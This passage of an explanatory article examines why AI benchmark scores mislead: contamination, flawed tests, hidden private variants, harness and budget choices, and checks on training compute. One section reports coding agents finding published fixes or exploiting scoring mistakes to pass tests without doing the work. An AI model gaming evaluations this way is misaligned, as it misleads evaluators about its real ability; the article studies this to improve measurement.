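| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 300, SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 110, newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 |
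| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89, DeepSWE | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 89, DeepSWE | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |

Gemini's fall is not comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues gave it the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, new names had the largest effect, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points alone, while rewording the problem description lowered them by at most 2.0. The models therefore relied on recognising the code. Some of that recognition is legitimate knowledge, since a programmer who knows Django, a popular web framework, will also find a bug in it faster. The falls measure dependence on familiar code in general, and memorised fixes are only part of that.

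Chen and colleagues used the 110 newer tasks to check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder. GPT-5.4-mini did equally well with and without the disguise, which suggests that it didn't. But the check is weak, because it used only one model and that model solved only about 19 of the tasks. The same proportional drop as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a loss that small.

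The DeepSWE comparison had no such check, so its falls could come from leaked tasks, from training aimed at tasks of this type, or from changes that made the tasks harder. Leaked tasks are a less certain explanation because the article *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* had judged DeepSWE's problems unlikely to be in models' training data. Chance is unlikely to explain Kimi's fall. If we treat the two scores as independent single runs on 89 tasks, the margin of error for Kimi's fall is about 12 points. For DeepSeek it is about 13, which makes its fall borderline. The true margins are probably smaller, since the tasks correspond one to one and the models attempted each one more than once.

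Drops like these show that a score does not carry over to fresh or altered tasks, but not that the model lacks the ability. Kimi still solved 68% of the altered tasks, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash solved two-thirds of the disguised ones. An unsuitable harness can also cause a poor result on a retest.

Other evidence points to contamination of SWE-bench Verified. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models could name the files involved in a problem up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but at most 53% of the time for projects outside it. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it classified as contaminated and recalculated the scores of the ten leading entries. The scores fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, which would lower a score of 75% to about 66%. On tasks rated as one to four hours of work, all ten scores fell by more than 20%.

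### Errors in the scoring

OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons. OpenAI had a model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

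The other reason is that many of the tests reject correct solutions. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In some, the tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. The 59.4% covers only these difficult tasks, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to the whole benchmark. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500.

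Flawed tests lower the scores of models that follow the instructions, and they reward models that have memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model referred in its written reasoning to a setting that the tests required but the description didn't, and correctly recalled which version of the software had introduced it.

Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote stricter tests for 251 of the 500 tasks, and these rejected 2,184 of 11,041 proposed fixes. The scores of the top five agents fell by an average of 14.6 points, and all of the top 30 changed rank. The evaluation group METR (2026) reports that project maintainers would not accept many of the fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests. METR does not consider this a basic limit on the models' abilities, since better prompting or human feedback might help.

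OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. In a later audit, OpenAI reported that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and judged nearly 30% of the tasks to be broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation. If every broken task rejected correct work, a model that relied only on the instructions could score about 70% at most. The best score was higher, so either some of the broken tasks can still be passed fairly, or the best models had information that the instructions did not give them.

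### Answers found during the test

Agents with internet access sometimes look up published solutions they haven't memorised, and some agents exploit mistakes in the scoring to pass without doing the work. Evaluators can't detect this from the final score, so they read the transcripts (step-by-step records of what an agent did), often with the help of another model.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a check for leaked answers by Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool. Cursor used a model to audit 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro, without showing it which attempts had passed. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where the agent had found the existing fix. Cursor then reran the benchmark with the projects' history removed and internet access restricted. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%,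 and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point, so the restrictions probably don't make the tasks much harder in themselves.

The two ways of correcting Opus 4.8's score give very different results. If evaluators count every looked-up answer as a failure, it scores about 32%. When the agent had to work without those answers, it scored 73%, so it could solve most of those tasks by itself. The first figure measures how often the agent did the work in the original test, and the second is the better estimate of its ability. A company that reports a corrected score should say which method it used.

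### Private variants and the Llama 4 entry

Developers can also raise a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The best-known dispute about this concerns LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena that ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a request, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, on a scale where a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time.

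*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names and keep the results private. Between January and March 2025, the paper counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking.

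Reporting only the best score from several variants can inflate the result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests 27 identical models and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The largest of 27 independent random errors averages about two standard errors, so the best score will typically be about 20 points too high. Real variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same requests, which reduces the effect. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants had the same effect as 5 to 19 independent ones.

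Singh and colleagues tried this on the site with two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the difference was within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each score. That is true, but a developer that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of error.

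The size of the benefit is less clear. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests a large one, but their paper gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena replied that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes arrive after release. It added that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first response had avoided the main problem, that developers could try dozens of models and hide the weaker results.

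LMArena's estimate covers only luck. Private testing also helps a developer find the variant whose style voters like best, and new votes don't remove that advantage. The advantage can be large. In April 2025 an "experimental chat version" of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which customers could not download, ranked second on the site. Its answers were longer, with more formatting and many emoticons. LMArena later said Meta should have made clear that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. When LMArena tested the standard version, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Many models had nearly equal scores, so the fall in score was less dramatic than the fall in rank.

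Meta denied training Llama 4 on test questions, and the difference between the two versions doesn't imply that it had. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". As The Decoder reported, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

LMArena has since changed some of its rules. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records a new calculation in July 2025 that gave wider margins of error and therefore more ties. Since September 2025, if a model took part anonymously before its release, the site has labelled its score "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. The site, now called Arena, also addresses the mismatch in the Llama 4 case in the April 2026 version of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. A developer that wants a score for an early-access model must confirm in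 writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the entry if the released version differs.

Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish the result of every private test and to limit the number of variants tested at once, suggesting a maximum of three. Arena still allows developers to test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test ends. The public ranking therefore doesn't show how many versions a developer tried before releasing one.

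## Controlled experiments: how the test set-up changes the score

A model's score depends on how the test is set up, even when the model has never seen the questions. Some of the largest published effects of set-up in controlled experiments come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026.

### What a model remembers between moves

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games designed by ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that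 baseline. A model can therefore score low because it took too many actions as well as because it left levels unsolved.

Anyone can play the 25 public games, but official scores come from a semi-private set, which had 55 games in mid-2026. The foundation's technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that its earlier benchmarks were similarly divided because top scores on public tasks could reflect contamination or tuning to those tasks.

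In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This surprised OpenAI, because the model had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its staff looked at the attempts and found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, and the model lost its early observations.

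OpenAI reran the public games with two changes. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced long histories with a summary (compaction). The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as many output tokens. The drop in tokens supports OpenAI's explanation, since a model that keeps its earlier conclusions doesn't have to work them out again. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

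OpenAI ran this experiment on its own model, using games that anyone could study, and reported only the combined gain from both changes. The result is good evidence that the original harness lowered Sol's score, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed or what Sol would have scored on the semi-private games.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize made the same kind of comparison on the semi-private games in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.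 Results for five of those levels are below.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

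The worst adapter score is 34 points higher than the best standard harness score. Across reasoning effort settings, scores span 45 points in the standard harness but only about three in the adapter. This is probably because a model without its earlier reasoning needs a lot of new reasoning on each turn to catch up, while a model that still has it can mostly continue with its plan.

Surprisingly, the maximum-effort run cost the least in both harnesses, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens than those in the other harness and took a little over a quarter of the time.

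The usual headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, takes the best of six results from each harness. At maximum effort in both, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. The choice barely changes the gap, but it affects how close Astra appears to a perfect score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used 99.9%, while a draft OpenAI had sent to journalists gave 98.6%, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A 1.3-point difference between single runs on 55 games is too small to show that high effort is better than maximum.

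ARC Prize also compared Astra's actions with those of about 500 members of the public. At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure for longer.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It uses the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to how customers use the model. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

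### Which ARC-AGI-3 scores are comparable

After the launch, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW published the same comparison and later explained that it was a mistake, because Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% on the semi-private games, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

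The task set can mislead in the same way, as these results show.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | Public | 95.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

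In the same harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The right starting point for measuring the effect of OpenAI's settings is therefore 13.3%, because starting from 7.8% would overstate the effect by 5.5 points.

Schema, a harness by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens on the screen, and use it to plan. Sol's 95.35% with Schema suggests that the older model already had much of the ability to play these games. But Zeng and colleagues reported the score themselves, and their rule for rerunning games could only raise it. They first ran Sol at a lower effort, then used maximum effort to rerun every game that had scored below 80, and kept the better result for each.

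Software vendors have reported similar scores. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares its score for Claude Opus 5 with the model's official 30.16%. The vendor ran 25 games, the same number as in the public set, and gave the model tools to write and run code. The two scores therefore come from different harnesses and, it appears, different sets of games.

By December, the gap between scores in the two official harnesses had narrowed for the best models but remained large. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard harness, at 81.2%.

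ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 97.72% for Fable 5.2 and 97.46% for Argon. Argon's figure matches its adapter score, so Fable's is probably an adapter score too. If so, the ranking depends on the harness. Fable leads GPT-6.2 by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by about two with adapters. The gap between Fable and Argon also shrinks from 31 points in the standard harness to 0.26 with adapters.

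A good harness can also greatly improve a smaller model's score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. The entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which ranked entries while the competition was running. Frieder also used further training and attributes the result to many complementary choices, so the score can't be credited to the harness alone.

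### When a budget hides an ability

The limit on answer length can also change the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave the small model Qwen3-8B 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum number of tokens per answer. With a limit of eight tokens, the model scored 0.08%, because the software cut off every answer before it reached the result. The score rose to 51.55% with 256 tokens, 92.04% with 512 and 93.18% with 1,024, while the share of answers cut off fell from 100% to 59.2%, 3.0% and 0.2%. A high share of cut-off answers is a warning that the score partly reflects the token limit.

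Verma also scored the same model answers using three different rules for finding the final number in the text. The scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

Modern agent benchmarks need much larger budgets, and few evaluators have tested the effect of raising them. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did so for the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They added the institute's earlier data on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. One cybersecurity benchmark has 71 tasks in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, is a single simulated attack with 32 steps.

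All the models in the main experiment used the same simple harness, which summarised long histories. They could submit up to 999 answers in each run, although the software ended a run if the model kept giving the same answer. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five of these runs the harness reported whether each submitted answer was correct, and in the other five it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

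The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual budget for each benchmark and the largest one tested. For the two coding benchmarks, the usual budget is the top of a range that McFadyen and colleagues estimated from time or turn limits. The last column shows roughly how much the score rose per tenfold increase in budget, calculated by dividing the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget increased.

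| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

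In this harness, a token budget 625 times as large barely improved scores on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by doctors. The small gain on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, is weaker evidence that more tokens don't help, because its usual budget was already large and the experiment increased it by only about a third. Its score was rising faster per tenfold increase in budget than the score on Humanity's Last Exam, though an estimate from such a small increase is imprecise.

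The FrontierMath gain was measured on 12 problems, so each problem is worth 8.3 points and the average gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. Gains also varied widely between models (±11 points). McFadyen and colleagues add that the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is too uncertain to use as a correction to other FrontierMath scores.

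Telling models whether they were right had the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Repeated submissions raised the score over the first answer by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. A model that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another. Feedback had a smaller effect on SWE-bench Pro (a rise of 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without) and no statistically clear effect on the other three benchmarks.

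Whether such feedback is fair depends on the job. A coding agent can often run tests to check its work, and a proof checker can reject a faulty proof. But someone who asks a hard history question usually has no automatic checker to reject wrong answers until the model gets it right.

### How to read a curve of score against compute

McFadyen and colleagues argue that evaluators should publish a curve instead of a single score. The horizontal axis shows the tokens used, usually on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step multiplies the budget by the same factor. The vertical axis shows the share of runs that had succeeded by that point. A model whose curve starts further left solves its first tasks with fewer tokens, but another model's curve may end higher because it eventually solves more tasks. If the two curves cross, which model is better depends on the token budget.

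The right-hand end shows whether the test went far enough. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope there as

slope = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where *B* is the largest budget and *y* is the score in percentage points. If a model has solved 60% of tasks after 5 million tokens and 63% after 10 million, the slope is 3/0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. They treat a curve as flat if the slope is below 1.

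If a model's score is still rising at the largest token budget tested, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A run that reaches the token limit counts as a failure, even if the model was about to succeed. On Terminal-Bench, 13.2% of the runs with feedback ended this way. All six models were still improving on that benchmark at 10 million tokens, and all ten tested on the 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million. A low hacking score at a small token budget therefore doesn't show that a model is harmless.

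A flat curve shows only that more tokens don't help with that particular harness, tools and feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the curve for Opus 4 flattened without feedback but was still rising with it.

Budgets can also distort comparisons between older and newer models. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early as the budget grew, while those of later models generally kept rising. Testing only at a small budget would therefore understate the difference between generations. A company can overstate it by giving its new model a large budget and quoting an older model's score from a small one. Comparing models at the same budgets, over a wide range, avoids both errors.

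The same approach works with cost on the horizontal axis. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses a line to connect one model's results at different reasoning efforts. Such lines usually rise to the right and then level off, but Astra's best run in the standard harness was also its cheapest. Readers should therefore take the cost from the chart rather than guess it from the name of the setting.

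### One attempt, the best of many, or a vote

A benchmark score also depends on how the evaluator counts several attempts at one task. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. With one attempt, it scores 30% on average. If the evaluator allows five attempts and accepts any success, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the evaluator instead requires a majority vote, with at least three of the five attempts correct, the chance is 16%.

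If a model has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at a task, it scores 70% with one attempt, 99.8% if any success in five attempts counts, and 84% if a majority vote of the five decides the answer. Accepting any success always raises the score. Voting raises it on tasks the model usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong, unless its wrong answers vary so much that the right one is still the most common.

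Researchers write the any-success score as "pass@*k*", where *k* is the number of attempts. It shows what a model can achieve if something else can recognise the correct answer. A vote needs no such check, so it better reflects what a user could get automatically. "Best of *n*" is more ambiguous, because it can mean either that a program or another model chose the best answer without seeing the solution, a method customers could also use, or that the evaluator chose it after marking the answers.

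OpenAI's launch figures for Astra, quoted by Willison, included a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" on a reverse-engineering test. If the attempts at each task were independent, the average score for a single attempt could have been anywhere from about 70% to 99.2%. OpenAI labelled the score honestly, but it is not comparable with a rival's single-attempt score.

A single run can include several attempts. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model could not identify which one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The gains from larger budgets in their study are therefore better estimates of what models can find than of what they would give a user.

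A fair comparison of attempt rules also holds the total budget fixed, because ten full attempts use about ten times the budget of one. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting the run raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on SWE-bench Pro only from 67.3% to 70.1%. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with the ten short runs. Another guess may be enough for a knowledge question, but hard mathematics seems to need a longer run.

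### Companies that serve the model, and machines that run the test

Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. It considers the harness the most important choice in setting up such a test, so it lists Terminal-Bench scores for combinations of a model and an agent program, not for models alone. Even with the same harness and budget, a test involves other software and hardware that announcements seldom mention.

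For open models, the company that serves the model can affect the score as much. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, four times each, and the scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Others rejected requests when they were busy, and Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if three retries failed. One provider did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three levels. The problems were worse for a newly released model than for an established one, which matters because evaluators want to test new models quickly.

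Most of these faults lower scores, and an unsuitable connection to the model can too. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the common one that most providers offer. An independent score below the developer's figure therefore doesn't prove that the developer exaggerated. Epoch AI reproduces known scores first and resolves errors before it publishes, which takes time and money.

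The computer an agent runs on can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which the agent installs software, writes programs and runs them. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and changed only the computing resources, from strict limits at the benchmark's recommended level to no limits. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points, more than chance would explain.

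The rise came partly from fewer system faults and partly from methods that the extra resources made possible. Under the strict limits, a brief peak in memory use could make the system shut down a task, and 5.8% of tasks failed through such faults. At three times the recommended resources, the share fell to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, faults fell by another 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4, because the agent could now use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of standard tools, which uses up the memory under strict limits, while others write the mathematics themselves and need very little.

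Strict limits therefore favour agents that write efficient code, and generous ones favour agents that use heavy tools. Both choices are valid, but they test slightly different skills. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points on such benchmarks unless both tests used the same documented configuration. The limited number of tasks adds a further margin of error.

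Benchmark designers can reduce the problem. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set resources for version 4.0 and now gives agents eight hours per task, so that the leading models rarely run out of time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found other faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.958).

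The ranking was less stable on ARC-AGI-3, where changing the harness apparently reversed the order of the leaders. The faulty tasks had held back most agents in similar ways before they were repaired, but the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness lowers some models' scores far more than others'. A ranking from one harness therefore can't substitute for a ranking from another.

### For and against a standard harness

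The main argument for a standard harness is that it makes the test conditions equal. If each company uses its own, nobody can tell whether the winner has the better model or the better engineers. Epoch AI points out that companies can also adjust a harness to the benchmark until the score improves. A standard harness with a minimal interface also suits what ARC Prize wants to measure, because it believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to play these games that way and decide for itself what to write down. Outsiders can also check more of what happened, because they can see those notes but not the reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserves.

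OpenAI objects that equal conditions aren't necessarily neutral. It trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, and its products work that way, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests the model in a state that few users encounter. The objection has merit because the features contain no information about the games and, as TNW notes, any developer who uses OpenAI's interface can turn them on.

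This distinguishes the adapter from a harness built around the benchmark. Schema's instructions fit games with fixed rules, so its success is weaker evidence of ability in office work or research, where the rules are rarely as clear. Even a score obtained with general tools needs careful interpretation. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code during the games, it noted that its human testers had not had such tools, so the result reflected the model and its tools together.

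A standard harness can also change over time. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the foundation had reworded its default prompt to invite models more explicitly to carry notes forward. The foundation also planned a hard limit on the cost of each game after Opus 4.8 used more than $10,000. Both changes could affect scores, so a long series of results from "the standard harness" may not all come from the same test.

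ARC Prize's decision to publish both scores is the best solution so far, because the right score depends on what the reader wants to know. The standard score suits a researcher comparing models given the same limited help. A customer needs the score with the features they will have, compared with rivals' scores in the harness each rival's developer recommends. For a safety decision, the highest credible score matters most, since someone misusing a model can choose the harness that works best.

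## Physical estimates: checking training compute and hardware

Besides scores, some announcements state how many chips trained the model and who made the chips. Outsiders can't inspect a training run after it ends, but they can estimate how much computation the training required and how much the chips could have done in that time.

### The work a model requires

The first estimate uses only the model's size and the amount of text it learned from:

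training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Training adds two more calculations of the same size, one to pass the error in the model's output back to earlier parts of the model and one to find out how each parameter should change. These add about 4 FLOP, so training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token.

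Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is a good worked example because the company disclosed both inputs. The model card, *LongCat-2.0*, gives about 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²), or about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using the headline figure of 1.6 trillion parameters instead would give 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 33 times too high.

The formula leaves out attention, the part of the calculation in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes more calculation as the text gets longer, and for very long texts it can take more than everything else combined. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), states that with a million tokens of preceding text, V4-Pro needs only 27% as much calculation per token as the older V3.2. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so it needs at least 98 billion FLOP per token. V3.2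 must therefore need at least 363 billion FLOP per token at that length, although its 37 billion active parameters account for only 74 billion.

The omission matters less for LongCat, because only "hundreds of billions" of its 35 trillion training tokens, roughly 1% to 3%, came from million-token texts. If those tokens took five times as much compute as the formula assumes, the estimate would rise by about 4% to 10%.

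The token count is also slightly uncertain. Yang's *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, gives "over 30 trillion" tokens, which would lower the estimate to 8.6 × 10²⁴. The formula covers only the main training run, not earlier experiments or later training.

Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, gets the same 1.0 × 10²⁵ and calls it an order-of-magnitude estimate. That description is cautious, because the developer has disclosed both inputs and the known omissions come to tens of per cent. The error can be much larger when an input is missing. Moonshot AI has not disclosed how many tokens it used to train Kimi K3, so Cunningham assumes the same number as for LongCat, 35 trillion. If the true number is twice that, his estimate for K3 is half of what it should be.

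### The work the chips could do

The second estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × productive time

Productive time is the length of the run minus the hours lost to failures and restarts. Meituan says it used more than 50,000 domestic chips, and Cunningham assumes they were similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B. He doesn't state the 910B's peak speed, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts it at about a third of that of Nvidia's H100, which can do roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That suggests about 330 trillion for the 910B. Cunningham uses 30% for utilisation, the figure Huawei reported for a well-tuned training run on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

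With these assumptions, the cluster does 50,000 × (3.3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.30, or about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. It needs about 24 days of productive time to reach 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If 71% of the elapsed time was productive, the run took 33 days, which is Cunningham's base case.

Neither percentage is known for this run. Cunningham considers productive shares from 40% to 75%. The table shows how many days the run would take at both ends of that range and at three levels of utilisation.

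| Utilisation | Days if 40% of the time is productive | Days if 75% of the time is productive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88 | 47 |
| 30% | 59 | 31 |
| 40% | 44 | 24 |

The longest time is almost four times the shortest, so the second estimate is much less precise than the first. Cunningham's own range for training Kimi K3 on 50,000 newer Huawei chips is similarly wide, from 33 to 146 days.

### How the estimates check each other

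The two estimates should give the same total. If a company discloses all but one of the inputs, a reader can solve for the missing one and check whether it is credible. LongCat's training would take 50,000 chips of this kind seven days at full speed without interruption. A 33-day run therefore uses about 21% of their theoretical capacity, which is unremarkable. If Meituan had claimed to do the same work in 33 days on 5,000 chips, the chips would have had to run at more than twice their peak speed, which no software improvement could make possible.

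Other details in an announcement can provide further checks. Yang reports a steady rate of more than 1 trillion tokens a day, so 35 trillion tokens would take less than 35 days. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a third-party summary of a Meituan post, gives a training time of more than a month. Both figures are close to the 33-day estimate.

The model card also gives the training time as "millions of accelerator-hours". Cunningham's base case of 1.7 million accelerator-days is about 41 million accelerator-hours, so the two agree only if "millions" means tens of millions. The actual figure is very unlikely to be below ten million, because training would take 8.5 million accelerator-hours even if these chips ran at peak speed.

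Shen quotes Meituan as saying that it trained the model on "tens of thousands of AI ASIC superpods", but the same arithmetic shows that "tens of thousands" must refer to the chips. A superpod is a group of up to 48 machines with fast connections between them. If each machine holds eight chips, a full superpod has 384, and 50,000 chips fill about 130 superpods. Even 10,000 superpods would need 3.8 million chips, while Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026.

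This agreement makes Meituan's account plausible but doesn't independently confirm it, because the chip count, the token count and the daily rate all come from Meituan. A company that wanted to mislead people could publish figures that fit together, so the check is better at catching careless exaggeration than a carefully prepared false account.

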